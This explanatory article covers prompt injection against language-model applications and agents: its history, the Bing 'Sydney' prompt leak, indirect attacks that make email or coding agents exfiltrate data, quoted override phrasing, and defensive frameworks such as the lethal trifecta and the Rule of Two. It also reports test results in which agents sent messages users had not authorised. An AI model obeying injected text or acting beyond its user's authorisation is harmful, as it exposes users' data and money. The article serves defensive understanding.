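# Prompt injection attacks on language model applications and the case for limiting what is published about them

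## What is prompt injection, and how does it differ from jailbreaking?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that reads text and writes replies. The attacker places instructions in the model's input that they have no authority to give, and the model follows them. For example, a translation tool might print a joke instead of the translation, or an email assistant might forward private messages to a stranger. The attacker doesn't need to break into a computer to do this.

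Prompt injection got its name in 2022, when companies had begun to build products on GPT-3, a model that OpenAI charged programmers to use. Both the products and the first attacks on them were simple.

### How an application builds a context

Before each answer, a language model reads instructions and data together in a single sequence of text called its context. The application, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles this sequence. It starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions on what the product is for and how it should behave, and then adds the user's request. Many applications also search a collection of documents and paste in passages that seem relevant, so that the model can answer from material it never saw in training.

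A harmless accident shows the effect of this pasting. In *Prompt injection*, a series of posts running since 2022, the British programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes a demonstration chatbot that someone had built to answer questions from the documentation of one of his programs. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot replied in the character of a witty gerbil. The documentation didn't cover the subject, but a search of this type always returns the nearest match, which in this case was a sample command in some old release notes that asked a model to pretend to be a gerbil. The application pasted that passage in beside the question, and the model treated the sample command as an instruction.

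More is at stake when the model is an agent, a language model that can take actions through tools, such as sending email or running code. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop. The agent receives the developer's and the user's prompts, fetches background documents if it has a store of them, and may work out a plan. It then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details the tool needs. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, which the model reads when the loop begins again.

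An agent keeps receiving text after the user has stopped typing, and much of it comes from people neither the developer nor the user has ever dealt with. A chatbot that picks up a stray instruction writes something odd, but an agent that does so on one pass through its loop may call the wrong tool on the next. Wang and colleagues treat the developer's and user's prompts as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and stored documents and training data as something in between. Labels in the context mark the different types of text, but all the text sits in the same sequence, and any of it can affect what the agent does. Untrusted content is any text in that sequence that an outsider could have written or changed.

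### Direct injection and the origin of the name

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted an experiment with GPT-3. His prompt told the model to translate a text from English to French. The text was an instruction to ignore the directions above and give the translation as "Haha pwned!!", which GPT-3 did. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model, and told the model not to follow them, but the output did not change.

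Suppose a company sells this as a translation service. The developer has written the first line, the customer supplies the rest, and the software joins the two. A customer who enters Goodside's sentence overrides the developer's instructions. This is direct prompt injection, in which the user types the injected instruction. The exact text of an injected instruction is called its payload. Goodside's payload did no damage, and in this example it would harm only the developer, whose translation service would stop translating.

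The next day, Willison (2022) argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that the trick was a security flaw and proposed calling it "prompt injection". A Twitter user called @himbodhisattva had used the term four months earlier, on 13 May 2022, when asking whether services that wrap GPT-3 were open to the equivalent of SQL injection, "like, a prompt-injection attack?" Willison (2025) has since credited that tweet with coining the term. A private report to OpenAI dated 3 May had already described the flaw, and Preamble later made the report public in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*.

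The tweet and the blog post both took the name from SQL injection, a classic website flaw. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. A careless website builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types into a form, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can have the database run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately. Willison hoped at first that language models could be protected in a similar way, with separate fields for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with two such fields, and that injection through the data field still worked. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that this protection was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to carry over to models as they were then built. Prompt injection has a similar cause to SQL injection, but the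 same remedy does not work because of how models treat text.

Members of the public soon tried direct injection. In mid-September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. One user got it to announce that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. Another got it to recite its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work. Getting an application to print its system prompt came to be called prompt leaking.

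The best-known early case is a prompt leak from the chatbot that Microsoft launched in its Bing search engine in February 2023. Within days of the launch, Kevin Liu, a computer science student at Stanford, used injection to make it print the rules that Microsoft had given it. According to The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"*, he then got further internal details by making the model respond as if it were in a special developer mode. The rules gave the chatbot the codename Sydney and covered its tone, the languages it should use and the jokes it should not make about politicians. The extract that Willison (2023) posted on 9 February includes a rule against disclosing that name and another requiring Sydney to refuse any user who asks for the rules, since they are "confidential and permanent".

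A model can make up rules when asked to recite them, and The Decoder warned at the time that this list might be invented or out of date. Microsoft spokesperson Caitlin Roulston confirmed that the rules were genuine, and BGR quoted her description of them as "part of an evolving list of controls". The name was real too. In a statement reprinted by Fortune (2023), she explained that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature that Microsoft had begun testing in India in late 2020. The leak embarrassed the company but had little other effect. It is an unusually clear example of direct injection because the developer had written that users must not see the text, and a user got the model to reveal it using only typed messages.

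### Indirect injection

Goodside and Liu attacked applications they were using themselves. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places the instruction in content that the model later reads, such as a web page or an email.

Willison has explained prompt injection since 2023 with an imaginary email assistant called Marvin. The user asks Marvin to summarise the five most recent emails, and Marvin fetches them and adds their text to the model's context. One of the emails comes from an outsider and contains a sentence asking Marvin to forward all the user's mail to another address and then delete it. If the model takes this as an instruction, the user loses the mail. The user typed nothing wrong and may never see the sentence. The outsider had no password or access to the model, and needed only to know that an assistant like Marvin would probably read the message.

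*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection and introduced the term. The researchers observed that, until then, everyone had assumed the attacker was the person typing to the model. They sorted the ways an outsider's text could reach the model. It could sit on a web page or in a document until a search retrieved it, or arrive by email. A user could also copy it from an attacker's website and paste it into a chatbot. This last route is still an indirect attack, even though the user enters the payload, because the user is being deceived.

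Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on mock applications and on Bing Chat. The mock applications, built on OpenAI's models, had tools for searching, reading web pages, handling email and storing notes. These tools returned prepared content and could not reach any real system. Bing Chat could read the page open in Microsoft's browser if the user allowed it. The researchers put their instructions in their own local pages, so no public website had to host an attack.

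In one session, a researcher playing a journalist asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked friendly questions about the user's plans, work and name. Once it had a name, it urged the user to follow a link. The planted text had set persuasion as the goal without specifying a technique or topic, so the model came up with the small talk itself. Willison, in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, called the attack really clever and thought that letting chatbots read arbitrary text from untrusted sources was "a huge recipe for trouble".

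These demonstrations showed that such attacks could work, but they give little idea of how often one would succeed. The results were also uneven. Greshake and colleagues found that planted text could influence the code that GitHub Copilot suggests to programmers, but that the effect was much weaker in larger programs. Still, the paper changed what researchers studied. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues had collected by October 2025, 20 concerned indirect injection and 17 direct.

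### Where jailbreaking differs

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training is meant to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, and Willison wrote a post in March 2024 to distinguish them. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if it targets an application by exploiting the way it combines the developer's trusted prompt with someone else's untrusted text. Jailbreaking targets the safety measures inside the model and doesn't require an application.

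The attacks also differ in who the victim is. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot gets what they wanted, and any victim is someone else. That may be the public, if the answer helps with a crime, or the company behind the model, if an embarrassing screenshot of the answer circulates. In early 2024, Willison considered the screenshot the most common risk and said he could not recall a real crime that had depended on such help, though models have become far more capable since. In a direct injection, the victim is the developer, because a user has turned the product to another purpose or exposed the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the victim is normally the user, whose assistant did something other than what they asked.

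An injection can harm more than one party. Greshake and colleagues built a mock email assistant in which a planted message made the assistant forward that message to everyone in the user's address book, so the victims could include people who had never had contact with the attacker. But who is wronged does explain why a defence against jailbreaks may not work against injection. Willison imagines a company that buys an injection detector whose makers trained it on jailbreaks. The detector catches a sentimental plea for a napalm recipe but misses a polite request to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address, because nothing in the wording is objectionable. The same request would be normal office work if it came from the user. It is an attack only because a stranger wrote it, which can't be determined from the words alone.

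Many writers use the terms more loosely. Greshake and colleagues counted attacks that "circumvent content restrictions" as prompt injection, though Willison's definitions would usually make these jailbreaking. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, on the teaching site Learn Prompting, Sander Schulhoff (2024) admitted that he had always thought jailbreaking was a subset of prompt injection. A public discussion involving Goodside, Willison and Greshake changed his mind. Willison partly blames the name. In a Hacker News comment, he observed that people who have never heard of SQL injection take "prompt injection" to mean putting bad prompts into a model, which is close to a description of jailbreaking. Some of the research literature now distinguishes the two. Wang and colleagues, for example, left papers on jailbreaking agents out of their survey.

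Even with careful definitions, one attack can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. Greshake and colleagues noticed that Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, yet followed the same kind of text when it came from a web page. The web page text was a jailbreak delivered by indirect injection. The two also overlap when a developer writes safety rules into the system prompt instead of relying on the model's training. Willison's example is ChatGPT's image generator, whose prompt restricted what it should draw. A user who gets past such rules has injected an instruction that overrides the developer's and obtained output the rules were meant to prevent.

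An attack can resemble prompt injection but fall outside the term. In August 2026, Willison (2026) reported an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, and classified it as prompt injection. A reader objected that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website. The agent had run hostile code because of the files around it. Willison agreed and suggested calling it a "confused environment attack" instead.

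## Why do language models follow instructions in material they were only asked to read?

A language model can follow instructions in an email that the user only wanted it to summarise, because the email and the user's request share one context and the model has to work out which words to act on. Developers train models to respect the labels in the context, but nothing in an ordinary model forces it to do so.

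### One sequence of tokens

Software cuts the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers that the model can calculate with. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) explain in *ASIDE* that an ordinary model has only one embedding for each token. The word "delete" therefore starts out as the same list of numbers whether it comes from the developer's system prompt, the user's request or a stranger's email. The model has to infer from the surrounding text whether the word is part of an instruction to follow or part of material to process.

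The model uses these numbers to calculate which token should come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A mechanism called attention lets earlier tokens influence each calculation. This process produces both the model's replies and its tool calls, so a stranger's email feeds into the same calculation that determines whether the assistant deletes a file.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, work out a limit that follows from this design. Suppose a detector tries to tell trusted from untrusted text using only the numbers inside the model, and each source is equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is

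error = ½ × (1 − D)

where D, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sources differ in the numbers they produce. D is 1 if no pattern of numbers ever comes from both sources, and 0 if both produce the same patterns equally often. If D were 0.9, the best possible detector would still be wrong 5% of the time. The embeddings certainly overlap, since words such as "write" and "answer" appear in instructions and in ordinary documents. Deeper in the model, each token's numbers also reflect the tokens around it, and there the researchers assume an overlap without proving it.

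They conclude that no method working entirely inside such a model can guarantee protection. Their proof concerns the minimum requirement that a decision such as whether to call a tool should depend on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. A model could meet that requirement and still obey a plainly worded request in an email. The proof does not estimate how often attacks succeed or cover systems in which a separate program decides which tool calls to allow.

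### Role markers and training

Early language models continued whatever text they received. Given an arithmetic problem, a model might write another problem instead of the answer, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) recall in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Users worked around this by writing the prompt as a script, with one label for the person asking and another for the assistant, so that the most likely continuation was a reply. Developers later replaced the labels with special markers that the application inserts. They added more roles over time, including one for text returned by tools, which the model is supposed to use as information and never obey.

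These markers are also tokens in the sequence. A model learns what they mean from examples, much as it learns what a heading or quotation mark means, and at the same time it learns many other cues about who is speaking.

Training also gives models a strong tendency to follow instructions in text. After a model has learned to predict text, developers put it through instruction tuning, which trains it on instructions paired with good responses. Zverev and colleagues used a typical public collection of 51,800 examples, each containing a task, material to work on and a reference answer. In data like this the right response is to do the task, so the model sees many examples of following instructions and almost none of ignoring one. Wang and colleagues call the result an instruction-following bias, and 23 of the 37 attack papers in their survey describe attacks that rely on it. Developers now add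 training against injection, which stops many attacks, but they can't remove the bias altogether because it makes the models useful.

Researchers can test how well a model separates instructions from material it should only process by putting the same unrelated instruction in each, one at a time. A model that separates them well would carry out the instruction only when it appears among its instructions. Zverev and colleagues report that an earlier study by some of them found no model that did this reliably.

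To find out why models follow these instructions, Ye and colleagues built probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal numbers to estimate which role it has assigned to each token. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in five different role markers, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then put user-written text from 200 real conversations inside the markers for tool output. Across four models, the probes gave this text a 76 to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. The text's user-like style therefore affected the role the models assigned to it more than the marker did.

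The same measurement predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden request to upload a private file. The researchers kept the request the same and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the request registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. The surrounding text may have influenced the agent in other ways, and the probes covered only four models of moderate size. Still, the result fits the idea that models judge who is speaking largely by cues that an outsider can imitate.

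Position is another cue. The further text was from the start of the context, the less it registered as part of the system prompt, with or without inserted system markers. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why the later parts of long system prompts have less effect.

A model may ignore an injected request because it recognises where the text came from, or because the request resembles attacks in its training data. Ye and colleagues argue that current models rely mainly on the resemblance. That would explain why some models do very well on standard tests but fail when a person keeps trying new wording.

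### What a parameterised query separates

SQL injection, the database attack that prompt injection is named after, has a dependable remedy. Suppose a shop's website lets staff look up orders by surname. On a vulnerable site, the program inserts the surname into a command and sends the result to the database as one string. The database then parses the string to work out which words are commands and which are values, so a "surname" containing SQL can change the command.

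A parameterised query reverses the order. The program first sends the command with a gap in it:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The database parses this query and determines which operation to run. The program sends the surname separately, and the database puts it into the gap as a value. If someone types valid SQL into the form, the database only searches for a customer whose surname matches that text.

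Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because SQL has a formal grammar that determines what counts as a command, and the database always applies it before filling in the data. Developers often write a prompt with a gap in it and put an email there, but a language model has no earlier stage that fixes what it will do. It reads the completed text as a whole and calculates the next token. It also has to interpret an email to summarise it, whereas a database can search for a surname without interpreting it. If the email contains a request, a good summary may have to mention it, so the model has to process the words that could mislead it.

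On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. David C warns that many security professionals assume the two flaws are alike and therefore expect a similar fix. SQL injection has a fix because databases treat commands and data differently. David C argues that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the same way.

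The article instead compares prompt injection to a flaw known as the confused deputy, in which someone without special privileges gets a program that has them to use them on their behalf. Programmers can normally fix this flaw, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to limit what a successful attack could do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

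David C also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few were protected against them. Safer methods became standard only after a decade of break-ins, and companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software.

The centre's position is a judgement about how current models work, and it uses the cautious phrases "very possible" and "a good chance". Zverev and colleagues draw the same contrast with SQL but think a new design could partly supply the missing boundary. They modified a model to give data tokens different embeddings from instruction tokens, and in tests injections succeeded less often but were not eliminated.

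### From an email to an action

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant whose user asks it to summarise the day's unread emails and draft a reply to each. One email, from a stranger, contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to an outside address.

The user's request enters the context first. The model then calls a tool to fetch the unread emails, and all of them enter the context, including the stranger's. So far, the assistant has done what the user wanted.

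The model now calculates what should come next from a context that contains both the user's request for summaries and a stranger's request for a passport number. If the model follows the user's request, it writes the summaries and perhaps mentions that one of the emails is suspicious. If it follows the stranger's request, it writes a tool call that searches the mailbox for the number. The software runs the call because it is correctly written and the assistant has permission to search the mailbox. The number enters the context, and the next tool call sends it to the stranger. An ordinary permission check would not catch this, because the assistant is allowed to use both tools and the software has no record of whose words led to the calls.

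He and colleagues also give a formal version, which is easier to read with slightly simpler symbols. Call the user's task U. At step t, the model's context is

H(t) = (U, A(1) … A(t−1), O(1) … O(t−1))

where each A is an action the agent has taken and each O is an observation, meaning whatever the tools returned. The model draws its next action from a policy π, which gives each possible action a probability based on the context:

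A(t) ~ π( · | H(t))

The attacker has a different task, M, and can only alter an observation, turning O(t) into O′(t). They can't change the user's request, the system prompt or the model. The next context becomes H′(t+1), and the model draws its next action from π( · | H′(t+1)). The attack succeeds if the agent's actions together accomplish M. In the email example, U is summarizing the emails and drafting replies, M is sending the passport number, and O′(t) is the batch of emails that includes the stranger's.

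The attacker changes the model's input but leaves the policy π the same, and nothing in the definition of H stops an observation from affecting the choice of task. Because π is probabilistic, the same email may fail once and work the next time.

### Changing the action and changing the data

To get the passport number, the stranger needs the assistant to do something the user's task doesn't require, which makes this a control-flow attack. A developer can prevent many control-flow attacks by removing some of the assistant's tools. Without an email tool, for example, the assistant couldn't email the passport number to the stranger.

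A data-flow attack changes the information that an assistant's tools receive without changing which tools it uses. For example, when a user asks an assistant to pay an invoice, planted text can cause it to pick up the wrong account number. The assistant still makes one payment with the payment tool, as the user asked, but the money goes to the attacker. Removing the payment tool would prevent this, but it would also make the user's task impossible. He et al. therefore consider data-flow attacks harder to defend against.

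Wang and colleagues similarly found that defences that check tool calls against a policy did well against attacks that tried to switch the agent to another tool, but helped little against attacks that changed the details of a permitted call. They tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. The reason for the gap would apply to newer models too, because checking which tool the agent is using doesn't show whether details such as an account number are right.

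Planted text can also affect advice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested assistants that recommend products and offer help without waiting for a request. The attacker was a company that could write only the material about its own product. It had no access to the user's private information and gained no new permissions, and the facts about the competing products stayed the same. The company's text directed the assistant to promote the product, and the assistant used what it knew about the user's needs and history to supply personal reasons.

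The researchers used GPT-5 as the assistant and six other models or copies of it to play the users. In all 18 combinations of simulated user and test environment, users chose the company's product more often when the planted directions were present. The average increase ranged from about 34 to 77 percentage points across the three environments. Real people may be harder to persuade. But a security check would not flag any tool call in this attack, because the assistant was giving advice and the user made the final choice.

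### Why "never obey retrieved text" fails as a rule

If a developer made an agent treat everything it retrieves as information and never as an instruction, the agent couldn't do many of the jobs people want agents for. For example, a programmer may ask an agent to install software by following the README, a file of setup instructions that comes with the software. The restriction would suit a translation tool or an assistant that only summarises email.

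Researchers call these context-dependent tasks. *ARGUS* (2026) defines them as requests that an agent can't carry out from the user's prompt alone. The survey by Wang and colleagues found that 34 of 41 published defences could not support such tasks, because they accept only the user's prompt as a source of instructions. None of the five benchmarks it examined included these tasks. A defence that makes an agent ignore everything it reads can score very well on these benchmarks, because it blocks the attacks and isn't tested on the tasks it would prevent.

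Users can also give retrieved text different amounts of authority. *AttriGuard* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to read a web page and then email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page can determine which of the two gets the email, but it has no authority to make the agent email Carol. A user gives retrieved text far more authority by telling the agent to complete every item on a to-do list that an outsider can edit. If the outsider adds an item, the agent is following the user's instructions when it carries that item out. *AttriGuard* excludes this case from what its defence tries to prevent.

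A request to run a command is normal in a README that the user has chosen to follow, but it is an attack in a restaurant review. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) argues more generally that the security properties of an injection depend on the user's authorised task and the surrounding system as well as on the injected instruction.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) questions whether looking for instructions is the right approach. Its example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The right response depends on whether that statement is true. An agent that disregards such statements will also turn down people whose refunds really were approved.

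### How models judge authority

An agent that has to act on some of what it reads must decide which text to rely on. Evidence from 2026 suggests that models give weight to a text's stated origin, even when they cannot check it.

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave models problems with a proposed answer. For instance, a model might be asked for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, after a calculator has reported 137. The researchers presented the same wrong answers either as tool output or as a user's remark. All nine models in the arithmetic tests accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were presented as tool output.

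Wording had a similar effect within the user's own message. Models accepted a wrong number more often when the user said a calculator had shown it than when the user only said they believed it, with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. There was no calculator in either case. Kawada and Kellis point out that if the same text could have come from a tool or a user, a model can't identify its source from the text alone. Anyone who can write the text can therefore get the extra trust that models give to tools.

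On a set of logic puzzles, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still used that answer 93 to 100% of the time. These experiments measured whether models accept answers, and obeying commands may work differently. They are most relevant to data-flow attacks, where the attacker needs the agent to accept a false detail. Marking text as tool output is meant to stop the model from treating it as a command, but it may make a false account number more believable.

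Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested authority more directly, using an email assistant built on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should not have sent any replies, but it sent one in 50% of cases where the email contained an ordinary request and in 54% where the email claimed that the assistant had permission. The false claim made little difference because the assistant was already going beyond what the user had asked for.

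Newer models also went beyond their instructions, even without an attacker. In each of 100 test scenarios, a colleague's email thread included a task the user had authorised and a request to message an outside company, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 still sent 12% of them and the other two sent none. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 30% of requests that went beyond its assigned work when it had no history of the user's requests, but only 7% after it had seen examples of the user's normal, legitimate requests.

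Clear limits can therefore prevent many mistakes, but they don't tell an agent whether a particular claim is true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a short proof of this difficulty, which the refund example illustrates. Suppose the head of department approved the refund in one case, and a fraudster made up the approval in another. If the agent sees exactly the same information in both cases, it must pay with the same probability, p. It then pays the fraudster with probability p and refuses the honest claimant with probability 1 − p. Making the agent more suspicious lowers p, which reduces the first error and increases the second by the same amount.

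The proof does not show that such a pair of situations always exists. If the agent can look up the approval in the department's records, it can tell the two situations apart. Kawada and Kellis suggest a similar check for tool output, in which software checks a cryptographic tag outside the text the model reads. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect some ambiguity to remain, because each check covers only certain claims and an attacker can choose a claim the agent cannot verify.

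## What decides how much harm an injection can do?

Once a model has accepted an injected instruction, the damage depends mostly on what the surrounding software lets the model do. The same instruction can spoil a summary in one product and expose a company's servers in another.

### One sentence, three assistants

Suppose an attacker slips a sentence into a technical manual telling readers to send any passwords they can find to an outside address. Three assistants read the manual, and all treat the sentence as an instruction.

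The first is a summariser with no tools. It sees only the manual and the user's question, and the application shows its reply as plain text, so it cannot find passwords or send them anywhere. At worst, it writes a misleading summary that tells the user to email their password to the attacker as part of the setup. It can cause this harm without tools because the user trusts what it writes, but the user still has to act on it.

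The second is an email assistant that can search the user's mailbox and send email. An injection can make it find passwords in old emails and send them to the attacker. At worst, the user loses control of every account whose password was in the mailbox. This is possible because the assistant has permission to send mail to any address without approval. Without that permission, it could still search for the passwords, but it couldn't pass them on.

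The third is a coding agent with a shell, a program that runs typed commands. It works on a programmer's own computer, where some files contain the keys to the company's servers. At worst, the attacker gets those keys and can copy, change or delete anything the programmer could. This is possible because the agent can run any command with the programmer's own access. Removing an email tool wouldn't help, because a shell offers many other ways to send data over a network. On an isolated machine with no keys and no network connection, the same agent would have nothing worth stealing and no way to send data out.

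The attack's wording was identical each time in this example, so the differences in damage came from what each assistant could access. Wording still affects whether a model follows the injected instructions.

### The lethal trifecta

In the best-known account of these conditions, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally.

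People often give an agent tools so that it can access private data. Untrusted content can include images as well as text, and an email assistant is exposed to it because anyone can email its user.

External communication is the easiest of the three to overlook. Willison calls the possible routes "almost limitless", since any tool that makes a web request can send data out. Even loading an image can leak data, because the application must request it from a server that the attacker may control. A summariser that displays images from the web may therefore be able to leak data even if its developer gave it no tool for sending anything.

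Willison lists more than a dozen products in which he had seen this kind of theft demonstrated between 2023 and 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route the data left by. These fixes did not depend on making the model better at recognising attacks, which is good evidence for his emphasis on access.

Vendors can't do the same for combinations that users assemble themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, encourages people to mix tools from different makers. One tool might read private files, another might fetch public web pages and a third might send web requests. Each could be reasonably safe alone, but an agent with all three meets Willison's conditions. He advises users to avoid the combination entirely, which is hard because an ordinary email assistant needs all three capabilities to do its job.

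Willison has since pointed out that his model covers only data theft. An agent that deletes a user's files on a stranger's instructions does serious harm without sending data to anyone.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) fills that gap by widening the last condition. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

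- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a file or making a booking. A session lasts until the agent starts again with a fresh context. If a task needs all three properties within one session, Meta advises against letting the agent act without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

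Meta partly modelled the rule on a guideline for programmers working on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows code to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Browser programmers can avoid a whole class of bugs by switching to a safer language, but agent developers have no equally safe model to switch to, so Meta's version restricts what surrounds the model.

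Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant that receives a spam message that tries to steal private data. The developer could block the theft in three ways, each of which would make the assistant less useful. They could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, so that the message never enters the context. They could keep it away from real private data, which would suit a test environment but not a working inbox. Or they could let it send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

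Two of Meta's other examples show how the possible harm depends on what an assistant can access and do. A travel assistant reads the web and holds the user's private details, so a person must confirm every booking or payment. It also may not visit web addresses it has constructed itself, since it could put private details in them. A research assistant can contact any website, but it works in an isolated browser where the user isn't logged in to anything.

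Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change state may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data, so an agent without that property can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

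Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but developers must still judge which systems are sensitive, and that is hard. Most would readily class a payment system as sensitive, but a shared calendar or a company's social media account is less obvious. A developer who classes one of these as harmless could follow the rule and still let an attacker damage it.

Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports a broader objection from Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security. Fogel considers both models "helpful heuristics" but not complete defences, and says research has already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present. The shopping assistants described earlier are a plausible example, since they steered purchases without sending data anywhere or placing an order. Meta accepts this limit and says the rule does not cover less serious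 outcomes such as misinformation in an agent's reply.

### When a person has to approve

An approval step limits harm only if the person notices that something is wrong. In the email example, a user who sees a draft containing their passwords and a stranger's address probably won't send it, but a user paying an invoice may miss one changed digit in the account number. Meta warns that users may confirm a warning without thinking.

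Frequent requests make this more likely. A coding agent may run dozens of commands in an hour, and few programmers will study each one. Fogel argues that manual review and allow-lists (lists of commands approved in advance) can both fail when an agent is doing the work. In some attacks, he says, an allow-list helped the attacker because the agent already had approval to run the commands the attack needed.

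Willison thinks it is unfair to leave such decisions to users. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, it included a mode in which the agent works without the user's logins. He praised this because it limits the agent's access instead of relying on the user to pay attention. He was less convinced by a "watch mode" that is supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looks away. He tried it on GitHub and a banking site, and the agent kept working both times.

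Developers also have reasons to make agents ask for approval less often. Fewer interruptions make an agent more useful for long tasks, but they also give people fewer chances to catch an attack. Willison records in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for several paid plans. Auto mode lets the agent take many actions without asking first.

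### How long the text lasts

Injected text can keep influencing an agent after the agent first reads it, because the text stays in the context for the rest of the session. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on an agent with no defences, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and personal tasks. In tasks that took four rounds of tool use, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the text arrived in the first round, 15% in the second, 6% in the third and never in the fourth.

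Attacks that arrived in the first round also succeeded more often in longer tasks, rising from 16% of two-round tasks to 40% of three-round tasks and 61% of four-round tasks. The longer tasks may have differed in other ways, so length may not explain the whole increase. But the increase fits Wen and colleagues' explanation that each further decision gives the attacker another chance.

Some agents also keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or lessons from earlier work. An injection that gets into those notes can affect later sessions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a document found in a routine web search could corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. By then the user may have no reason to connect that session to the search.

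Lasting memory also complicates the Rule of Two, which counts properties within a session. An agent might read a hostile web page on Monday, with no access to private data, and save a note based on it. On Tuesday it might open the user's accounts and load the note as if the content were its own. Neither session appears to break the rule unless the developer treats saved notes as untrusted input.

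Researchers know little about how often this would work. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that continue from one session to another, so their scores don't measure this risk.

### How many agents read it

An email reaches the people it is sent to, but a popular web page or shared document may reach thousands of agents. The attacker writes the text once, and users bring their own agents to it. A rough estimate of the total harm is

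expected harm = N × p × d

where N is the number of agents that read the text, p is the share in which the attack succeeds and d is the average damage each time it does.

If an email to one finance office has a 10% chance of causing a £50,000 payment, the expected loss is £5,000. If 20,000 shopping agents read a web page that costs the user £100 in 1% of cases, the expected loss is £20,000. These invented figures show how an attack that nearly always fails can do more total harm than one aimed at a valuable target. The permissions and checks described above affect both the chance that an attack succeeds and the loss if it does.

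### Unit 42's severity levels

Someone who finds an injection on a public web page can usually tell what the attacker wanted, but not which agents will read the page or what those agents can reach. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had this problem when it classified injections it had found on live websites. Its *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) grades the injections by the attacker's intent and the harm that would follow if the attack worked.

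| Level | What the attacker wants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | To disrupt the output without lasting harm | Irrelevant answers; deterring automated copying of a site |
| Medium | To bias a judgement that doesn't involve money | A favourable rating for a job applicant; only positive reviews |
| High | To make money directly or spread scams | Approval of a fraudulent advert; an unauthorised payment |
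| Critical | To damage systems or expose sensitive data | Deleting a database; leaking contact details or a system prompt |

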